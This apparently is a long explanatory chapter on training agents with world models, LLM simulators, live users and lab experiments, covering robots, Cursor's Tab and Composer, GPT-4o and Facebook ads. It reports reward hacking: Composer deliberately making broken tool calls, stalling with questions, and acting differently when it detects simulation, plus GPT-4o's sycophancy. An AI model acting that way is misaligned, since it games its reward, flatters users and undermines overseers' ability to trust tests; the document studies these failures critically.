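- The world model trains on the stored records. It compresses each set of readings into a short code, then learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and the action.
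- The policy practises inside the model in episodes of 16 steps, and a critic estimates the reward that would follow after that.
- The updated policy goes back to the robot, and the new records correct the model where its predictions were wrong.

A four-legged robot that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. The researchers then began pushing it with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. SAC, a standard off-policy method with no world model, learned only to roll over.

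Two robot arms that used a world model learned to move objects between bins from camera images in 8 and 10 hours, and came close to the speed of people controlling the same robots. The methods without a world model learned only to pick an object up and drop it back in the same bin. But when a wheeled robot had to drive to a fixed spot, a method without a world model did about as well, so a world model doesn't always help.

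One of the arms stood near large windows and had trained at night. Its performance collapsed at sunrise and recovered after about five hours of further training. The task's physics had not changed, but the camera images no longer resembled those in the training data.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong prediction makes the rest of the episode wrong. A 16-step episode stays correct to the end 85% of the time, but a 300-step episode only 5%.

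Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, derive a general limit on the damage. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total reward in the real environment and $\hat{J}$ its expected total reward in the model. Each reward counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, which gives an effective horizon of $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, then

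$$|J - \hat{J}| \le L\,\varepsilon_R + 2\gamma L^2\,\varepsilon_P$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in any predicted reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of what happens next. Errors in these probabilities matter more over long horizons because a wrong step also affects all the steps after it. If $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.001 and the predicted rewards are exact, the limit is 0.18 out of a possible 10 for an effective horizon of 10 steps, but about 20 out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100 steps. A change to the policy is certain to help in the real environment only if it improves results in the model by more than twice this limit.

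Chen and colleagues expect both errors to be very small in practice. But the limit depends on the largest error in any situation, and training tends to lead the policy to situations where the model's estimates are too high. Suppose 100 actions are each worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, so a policy that chooses that action will earn about 0.75 in the model but 0.5 in reality. The critics that As and colleagues moved from simulation to real robots caused the same problem.

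*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) found this problem in text-based environments that a language model simulated from a prompt. Agents succeeded more often there than in a more faithful simulator, but far fewer of their action sequences worked when the researchers replayed them in the real environment. For instance, if the language model wrongly lets an agent take a cup from a locked cupboard, it may then describe a consistent world in which the agent has the cup. Replaying the actions would reveal this mistake, which a check of the later steps for consistency would miss.

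### Practising around real attempts

One way to limit these errors is to keep the simulated episodes close to real ones. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the movements recorded in a robot arm's real attempts. A video model, pretrained on a large collection of videos, predicted what the cameras would have shown, and a separate reward model marked each predicted attempt as a success or a failure. The policy learned from a mixture of real and simulated attempts, with at most 30% simulated.

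The team compared this method with HIL-SERL, which combines robot practice with human corrections, on five tasks such as inserting a block in a hole. Each task began with 20 demonstrations. The simulated attempts raised average success from 56% to 82% and cut average training time from 83 to 64 minutes. Training steps fell by 59%, but the 23% drop in training time better reflects how much robot practice the method saved. Success on the hardest task, moving a ring from one peg to another, rose from 10% to 42%.

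A policy trained only inside the model averaged 69%, though it reached just 23% on the ring task. It needed no robot practice of its own, but it used the same world model, which the researchers had refined with real attempts.

After training on demonstrations alone, the model's video predictions scored 10.3 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Training on the robot's own attempts raised this to 28.4, which corresponds to a squared error about 65 times smaller. The test clips also came from robot attempts, so they favoured the model that had trained on similar footage. Still, there is good reason to expect a large difference, because people giving demonstrations mostly succeed, so the recordings show little of what happens when the gripper misses.

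How the learner uses simulated data also matters. WorldSample uses less of it while the policy is still uncertain, and it balances simulated successes against simulated failures. Without the reduction under uncertainty, success on the insertion task fell from 95% to 61%, slightly below the 63% that HIL-SERL reached with no simulated data. Without the balancing, it fell to 76%. Without either, it fell to 86%, and training took more than twice as long. Oddly, success fell less when both were removed than when only one was, so these results are probably too noisy to show how much each contributes.

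*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested seven learned models as training environments for robot policies. In simulated tasks, all seven produced better policies than imitation alone, but none matched training in the original simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the models completed 25% and 30% of the task on average, compared with 10% for the imitation policy.

### Improving without more robot time

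In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 40 to 200 demonstrations per task, then improved it without any practice on a robot. Their policy network generates both a short video of the task and the robot commands meant to carry it out. After training on the demonstrations, half of its videos showed a completed task, but a separate world model predicted that the commands would complete the task in at most 13% of cases.

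The team used this mismatch to compute a reward. Commands scored higher if their predicted result looked like the generated video and if the final frame looked like a picture of the finished task. The team kept both video predictors fixed, so the policy could raise its reward only by changing the commands.

On a real arm, average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, with 30 to 90 trials per task. Closing a laptop improved from 22% to 68%, and stacking four cups from 33% to 83%. The network could already generate a picture of the task done successfully, and the training helped it find movements that matched it.

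Results inside the model were a poor guide to when training should stop. In an experiment on the laptop task, the reward kept rising, but success measured in the model peaked after 9 to 11 updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues warn that this measure does not directly track success on the real robot, so developers still need real tests to choose the best version of the policy.

### Planning 1.2 seconds ahead

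A controller can also use a world model to plan each movement as it goes. Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, did this on an 11.5-ton excavator, whose hydraulics respond late and unevenly to commands. Every 40 milliseconds, the controller samples thousands of possible command sequences, predicts their results over the next 1.2 seconds, and forms a plan. It carries out only the first command, then measures the arm's position and plans again, so prediction errors have little time to build up. Training also penalises the errors that accumulate when the model makes ten predictions in a row, each based on the one before.

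The controller started with two minutes of random movements and no demonstrations. After 20 minutes on the real machine, it was about as accurate for its speed as earlier learned controllers had been after 100 to 150 minutes on a slightly larger excavator. After 40 minutes, the arm was on average less than a centimetre from its intended path. In these tests the arm moved through the air. Digging would add soil and changing loads, which the model was not trained on.

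The comparison with other model-based algorithms is less direct because it took place in a learned simulator of an excavator. The new method needed 20 episodes there to reach the performance that took an earlier method more than 100.

The excavator data could also be reused for different goals. The researchers trained three models, each while the machine pursued a different goal, such as keeping to a timetable or moving as fast as accuracy allowed. Each model then worked with all three goals without retraining. The arm responds to a valve in the same way whatever the goal, so the same hour of data can support several tasks.

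### Language models as software environments

Most software is easy to copy, but some is awkward to train agents in. An agent that deletes an item from a live website may be unable to restore it. Even with WebArena, a set of test websites, Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once and had to restart the servers by hand.

DreamGym replaces the website with a language model. The model receives the task, the history of the episode and a few similar recorded examples. It reasons about what the agent's action would do, then writes a description of the next page and a reward. When the agent solves a task on some attempts and fails on others, DreamGym also creates new versions of that task.

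The researchers compared DreamGym with ordinary training on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and WebArena. These are the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

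On the first two benchmarks, simulated practice nearly matched real practice, and simulated practice followed by a little real practice did better than either alone. On WebArena, DreamGym's success rates were between 9% and 15% for every model tested, although the paper's text describes them as above 30%.

The paper lists the DreamGym-only runs as using no real data, but this leaves out the data used to train the simulator. Each environment required 3,600 to 5,200 recorded episodes, or very roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps. Many of the recordings already existed in public collections, and smaller amounts also worked. With 10,000 recorded steps, success on WebShop still exceeded 50%. The saving in real data is therefore substantial, but much smaller than the difference between 80,000 and zero.

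*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one language model to simulate seven kinds of software environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. Training AI agents in 4,000 simulated environments improved their scores on two tests. A simulator like this can also produce, on request, faults that are rare in the real software.

### Simulated customers

A language model can also play the human in a conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers, who all dealt with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

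The simulated customers made the job easier by giving all their details at once, staying polite and rarely objecting to mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes similar evidence from another study, in which AI assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when the simulated users were more realistic.

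The people in the customer-service study were also playing a part, so they couldn't decide that they no longer wanted a flight. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. A simulator received each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way.

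The simulator closely matched the customers who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, while real customers did so 45% of the time. An agent trained against this simulator would probably learn to pitch too often. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant.

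Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether gains made in simulation carry over to real users, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning against different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. An assistant trained against a language model simply told to act like a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had first been trained on messages from real users, the figure rose to 58%.

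Larger simulators helped only if they had been trained on real messages. In an automated comparison based on real conversations, increasing the size of one of these simulators from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original assistant from 68% to 75%. The advantage of training the simulator on real messages was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user reacts.

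Some facts about people are hard to guess from general knowledge. For example, people are known to disclose more personal information when they have explicit control over it, but *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that some simulations produced the opposite result. The paper recommends using simulated people to suggest possible problems, but not to estimate how many real people would behave in a certain way.

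### Learned judges

An AI grader is a learned simulator because it predicts the score a person would give. Its mistakes are the $\varepsilon_R$ in the bound above. Training can exploit these mistakes even when the environment's responses are real, as DeepSeek found with its preference reward.

In the customer-service study, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of the people who took part in the conversations. The model rated the agent's human-likeness more than a point higher than they did on a short scale, and it overestimated how willing they would be to use the agent again. It judged task completion slightly more strictly than they did.

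The study's automatic check, which compared the final database with the expected one, was not a good substitute either. People considered 70.6% of the interactions that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, people were slightly less likely to be satisfied when the check passed (67%) than when it failed (70.6%). Rad and colleagues' $J$ would then be below zero, and training on the check would probably not make customers more satisfied. Errors in this version of the test may explain part of the disagreement.

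Suh and colleagues used different graders for training and automated testing, because an assistant can learn a particular grader's preferences. Using different graders doesn't reveal a bias that all of them share, so they also needed the 283 people.

### What simulated practice can add

Suppose 520 of 1,000 patients recover on a treatment. The true recovery rate is then probably between 49% and 55%. A model fitted to these patients can generate a million simulated patients, whose recovery rate will be 52.0%, give or take 0.1 percentage points. That precision applies only to the model, and the recovery rate of real patients is as uncertain as before.

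In the notation of information theory, let $F$ be an unknown fact, $D$ the real data, $S$ the simulated experience and $K$ everything the developer assumed or built in, including any pretrained model. Since the simulator produces $S$ from $D$ and $K$ alone, apart from random numbers unrelated to $F$,

$$I(S; F \mid K) \le I(D; F \mid K)$$

This is the rule that computation cannot add information, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its proof about policy gradients. Large savings in experience are still possible in practice, because most learners extract only a small part of the information in their data. After 20 minutes, the excavator's sensor records contained enough to control the arm, and planning with a model made that information usable. A pretrained video model also adds information to $K$ from millions of scenes that the robot never saw.

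A learned simulator is best at multiplying real data when its predictions are short or start from real situations, and when the data includes the kinds of mistakes the policy will make. It also needs new data as the policy changes, because a better policy reaches situations the old one never did. Role-played customers don't meet the condition about mistakes, because a prompt contains no record of the people who lost interest and left.

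Even a large set of medical records may lack the data a researcher needs. If no patient has ever taken two particular drugs together, and known biology doesn't establish how they interact, a model will still predict an outcome for the combination. That prediction is a guess, and using the model to simulate a million patients will only repeat it.

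## Products that learn from their users

A company whose product has millions of users can train on real people instead of simulated ones. The code editor Cursor has two systems that learn this way. (Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), but its engineers' reports use the old name.) One suggests the programmer's next edit and gets feedback within seconds. The other carries out whole programming tasks, and its feedback can take up to an hour.

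### A verdict on every suggestion

Tab, the simpler system, predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains Tab by policy gradient. Tab receives a request every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, for a total of more than 400 million requests a day. It handles as many requests in 20 minutes as DeepSeek's R1-Zero made attempts in its whole training run, though not every request leads to a suggestion.

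The engineers wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions. Often the programmer's next step can't be predicted from the code, and then it is best to show nothing. In 2022, a competing product, GitHub Copilot, used a separate small model to decide when to do this. The model used 11 features to score each situation, and the suggestion was blocked if the score was below 15%.

Jackson's team built the threshold into Tab's reward instead. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

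$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so Tab gains by showing it only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether Tab proposes a jump to another part of the code.

The trained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures aren't evidence that Tab got better at writing code.

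Each update to the model makes earlier user feedback out of date, so Cursor releases every new version to users and collects new feedback before updating again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Few companies have enough users to do this. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt by outsiders to reproduce the method with open-source software. They couldn't use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, because each request produces one response and one verdict. They also lacked users, so an AI judge scored each completion from 0 to 10. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9, overtaking a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series, which scored 6.5. The small model was trained to score well with a judge and the large one was not, so the difference may reflect the judge's preferences more than programming ability.

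### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands for a programmer. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated environments, which reproduce the programmer's computer well but don't include the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an additional training stage that uses live users.

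Cursor's editor records how people respond to the current version of its model, Composer. The company converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if no score has dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours.

One reason the batches have to be so large is that each user supplies only one attempt per request. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks points out that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same prompt. The benefit is easy to calculate for a pass-or-fail reward $R$. If $p$ is the pass rate of a task, and tasks differ in difficulty, then

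$$\text{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \text{Var}(p)$$

The first term is the variance from luck within a task, and the second is the variance from differences between tasks. If half of the tasks have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.16. Comparing many attempts at the same task removes the second term, which is nearly two thirds of the noise in this example. With live users, a critic can remove part of the second term by predicting how hard a request is, but it will have trouble predicting how patient or demanding the user is. Cursor has to average out the remaining noise.

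The data also has to be fresh. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For instance, if users complain that Composer's explanations are too long, and training continues on those complaints after the explanations have become short, it will shorten them further. However, keeping the data fresh wastes computing power. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the interview that learning from live users is "pretty inefficient" because processors sit idle for long periods.

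Training on a large, fresh batch of user data can still produce a version that is worse in some way the reward doesn't measure, so Cursor still relies on automated tests of each version before release.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

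### How Composer avoided bad marks

Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, thereby avoiding a negative reward.

Training encouraged broken calls even though it never used the examples that contained them. This is probably because Composer's valid attempts at hard tasks kept earning negative rewards, so each update made those attempts less likely and broken calls, which earned no negative reward, more likely. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem, but they fixed it by counting broken calls as failures.

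In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions can be useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. The engineers spotted the decline through routine monitoring and changed the reward.

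Tab's reward also encourages it to hold back when success is unlikely. Cursor wanted this behavior in Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. It suits Composer less well, because a user who asks for a bug fix and gets a question back still has the bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores their responses. They also argue that it is harder to hide, because real users complain when their work isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This second argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which are an obvious nuisance, but less so for flaws that users can't see, such as a security hole in code that appears to work.

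### Longer tasks and fewer verdicts

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of proposing an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower and rarer as agents work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Each piece of feedback should then be more informative, because the user will be judging finished work.

At five hours per cycle, Cursor can release about 1,750 versions a year. If it had to wait a week for each version's results, it could release 52. More users would make each update more accurate but wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. Cassano says in the interview that Cursor has been shortening its cycle but will eventually have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

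A single final reward also gives less information about each step when the task is long. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. It then trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues uses error messages in a similar way. The model learns more from each attempt, but a person or program must identify which step was wrong.

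Cursor has continued to expand its simulated training even though it has many users to learn from. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cassano explains that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage a "cherry on top". Live training may keep an advantage even over better simulators, because Cassano says the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

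### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably made the model agree with them more.

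Automated tests of the new version looked good, though none measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

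Collecting more feedback of the same kind would not have prevented this. More data reduces random error, but the problem was that users' approval in the moment differs from what is good for them. Suppose 54% of users approve of a flattering answer and 50% approve of a frank one. A test with a few thousand users would show that the flattering answer gets more approval, and a test with a million would show the same thing with more certainty.

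In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a sensible aim, but if satisfaction is measured over three months, each result takes three months to arrive. The company's other remedies avoid this delay. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and committed to blocking a release on its testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good.

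### Clicks, orders and purchases

Advertising offers better evidence about financial effects than coding tools do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta's existing version was trained to imitate a curated set of ads. The new version, AdLlama, had the same training, then also learned from clicks.

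Advertisers on Facebook often try several texts with the same picture and audience. The researchers collected pairs of such ads and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. AdLlama, written here as a policy $\pi$, then learned by PPO to write a text $y$ for an ad $x$ that maximises

$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha \cdot \text{length}(y)$$

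Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalises AdLlama for moving far from the imitation model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the third penalises long texts, which AdLlama would otherwise tend to write.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of the two models. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the test gives good evidence of an improvement but does not measure its size precisely. Advertisers also created 18.5% more text variations with AdLlama. Since Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, some of the extra clicks may come from having more texts to choose from.

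An advertiser usually wants sales, and clicks are a *proxy*, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare and noisy. By the formula for comparing two success rates, detecting a 6.7% relative improvement on a click-through rate of 3.1% takes about 113,000 independent views per version. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative improvement in purchases would take about 5.8 million views per version, so even one of the world's largest advertising companies has a reason to train on clicks. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether sales rose.

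*AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao and learns from clicks. In a 30-day A/B test, the system raised the orders credited to its suggestions by 10.31% and the value of goods sold by 10.68%. The share of users who came back within seven days also rose. Some of the buyers might have found the product another way, and the new system differed from the old one in other ways besides its use of reinforcement learning. A separate ten-day test isolated the effect of updating the system daily with new clicks, which raised the click-through rate.

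Improving a proxy doesn't always improve the outcome it stands for, though. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports two live tests of shopping recommendations trained against a reward model. In the first, two measures of engagement rose by only 0.09% and 0.14%, which could be chance, and the paper concludes that a higher reward-model score needn't lead to more engagement. A second version limited its updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable, and the measures rose by 0.43% and 0.35%, both statistically significant. The tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they don't show how much better the second version was.

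Whether a proxy works depends on how a policy raises it. An ad can get more clicks by describing a useful product clearly or by promising something the product doesn't do. Clicks may predict sales well in past data because most advertisers were honest. But a learner trained to maximize clicks can also find misleading texts, and clicks then stop predicting sales. The safest check is to measure the slow outcome too, at least for a sample of users, and see whether it moves with the proxy.

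### What an A/B test establishes

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, apart from the version they use. If a measure then differs by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference, for those users over that period. This is stronger evidence than a rising reward curve, which shows only that the model got better at earning its reward.

An improvement in the measure doesn't necessarily make users better off, because the measure may leave out what they care about. For example, Composer could raise the share of its edits that stay in the code by avoiding difficult edits and asking questions instead, but it would then be doing less work. Cursor's report of the test doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't include the number of edits or tasks completed. Tab's results are easier to interpret because Cursor published both the acceptance rate and the number of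 suggestions.

Averages can also hide differences between users. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, a model that can't tell them apart will earn the most approval by giving everyone short answers, and this will count as a success in the test. Jackson and colleagues are considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would help. But each version would learn from only a fraction of the data, and a small company might not produce enough feedback to train on.

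Cursor gives no sample sizes, error margins or starting rates for Composer's test. At Cursor's scale, chance is probably a smaller problem than selective reporting. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, about 7,300 edits per version would be enough to detect a relative rise of 2.28%. But companies choose which measures to publish. Suppose a company compares two identical versions on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one shows a significant difference is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many measures the company looked at, or how many earlier tests failed.

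Companies often keep their reward signals secret too. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano declined to describe the reward signal for Composer, so outsiders can't judge how closely it matches what users want or whether it included the published measures.

Published successes also come from a narrow range of tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies mostly use reinforcement learning for one small part of an existing system, where repeated decisions produce dense records and frequent feedback. Many papers that describe their results as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. The success of Tab and the Taobao system is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning would work on tasks where feedback is slow or rare.

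### Learning from people who may not know it

A learner has to try actions with uncertain results, and in a live product some of those actions will give users worse results than they would otherwise have got. Most users probably don't know this is happening.

The terms that companies ask users to accept mainly concern data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may train on a user's code, prompts and editor actions if "Privacy Mode" is off, and will not if it is on. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on interactions with the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot unless users opted out. The change excluded business customers. The University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that nearly all leading AI developers train on conversations by default.

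Agreeing to let a company use data is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. A programmer who opts out of training may still receive an experimental version of the model, and then bears the risk without contributing to what the company learns.

Companies can reply that every software update is a kind of experiment, and that a small randomised test exposes fewer people to an untested version than releasing it to everyone. This is a fair defence of A/B tests, but it applies less well to a system like Composer, which can send users a new version every few hours for as long as training continues.

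Consent matters more when a bad action can do more harm. An unwanted suggestion from Tab wastes a second, while a faulty edit from Composer may waste an afternoon, or do harm later if nobody notices it. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that the sycophantic version raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. A user in distress is also less able to notice that the advice has changed, or to press the thumbs-down button.

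Companies can learn with less exploration on users. AdLlama learned from tests that advertisers had already run for their own purposes. GitHub began with interaction data from Microsoft employees and reports that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. A company can also run a shadow test, in which the new policy makes decisions that nobody acts on, or estimate the new policy's results from old records. According to the economics survey, production systems record the probability of every action to make such estimates possible. The estimate weights each past result by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, as training does to correct for stale episodes. If the old policy chose an action 5% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, each past result of that action counts ten times, which also magnifies the effect of chance. If the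 old policy never took an action, the records contain no results for it, and the company has to try it on users to learn what happens.

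## Trials in laboratories and clinics

Trying an untested action in a laboratory uses up materials and time, and in a hospital it may injure someone. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biology experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes several hours of work, and many experiments take days. The results can also be hard to interpret. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only "partially informative".

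### Training a protein model on 89 experiments

The most direct way to use laboratory results is to turn them into rewards and update a model's weights. Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models*, did this with a model that generates proteins as strings of amino acids, much as a language model generates text. They wanted versions of a natural growth factor, EGF, that bind more tightly to its receptor, which drives several kinds of cancer. They measured binding by the dissociation constant, the protein concentration at which half of the receptors are bound, so a lower number means tighter binding. Natural EGF had a dissociation constant of 47.4 nanomolar.

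The team first trained the model to imitate 500 relatives of EGF. Three of the first six designs bound to the EGF receptor, about as tightly as natural EGF. After training on those results and on data from a public competition, 9 of 21 designs bound, and the best had an affinity of 12.3 nanomolar. The next two versions of the model did badly, one because of a poor training setting and the other probably because the team let the model drift too far from EGF. The team noticed that published measurements often disagreed with its own. For the last round it used GRPO and only its own measurements, and 16 of 22 designs bound. The best had an affinity of 5.5 nanomolar, binding about nine times tighter than natural EGF.

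The campaign tested 89 proteins in all, while the best earlier variant came from a library of about 12 million random mutants. Comparing these numbers overstates how much testing reinforcement learning saved, because the model had already learned from natural proteins and the team also used computer filters. In the last round, the team generated 10,000 candidates and picked the 22 it tested with filters chosen partly from earlier results. It is therefore impossible to tell from the campaign how much the training helped and how much the filters did.

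The first, second and last rounds used 49 of the 89 proteins, which leaves about 40 for the two versions that failed. A bad training setting therefore used up nearly half of the experiments, whereas in software it would have wasted some computing time.

### One round a week

When only a few hundred measurements are available, using them to steer a large model's output may be better than using them to update the model. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* found advantages in this approach for protein generators.

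*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated laboratory at the University of Illinois that made mutant enzymes, grew them in bacteria and measured their activity. After each seven-day round, the system retrained only a small regression model. Models of natural proteins chose the first 180 variants of each enzyme, and the regression model chose about 90 more in each of the next three rounds. After four rounds and fewer than 450 variants per enzyme, the best variant of one enzyme was 16 times as active as the original, and the best variant of the other 26 times.

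This method follows the same loop of proposing, testing and updating as policy-gradient learning, though the algorithm is different. The regression model's predictions matched the measurements only weakly but were good enough to choose a batch. In the third round for one enzyme, 82% of the 90 variants it chose clearly beat the best mutant from the first round. The researchers also tried 36 variants that added one mutation to the best double mutant, as a human designer might, and only 11% of these clearly beat the same first-round mutant.

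One of the enzymes, a phytase for animal feed, also evolved to suit the test conditions. The laboratory had put an additive in the samples to stop proteins from breaking down, and the improved enzymes were highly active only when one of its ingredients was present. Singh and colleagues quote an old saying in the field, "You get what you screen for", which also describes reward hacking in software.

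Control experiments can catch some of these errors. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), a news report on laboratory agents at Google, describes a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin. The system seemed to have found a better molecule until added controls showed that it did not recognise the target. Controls also use laboratory capacity, so part of that capacity must always be set aside for checking the reward.

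### Letting a language model read the results

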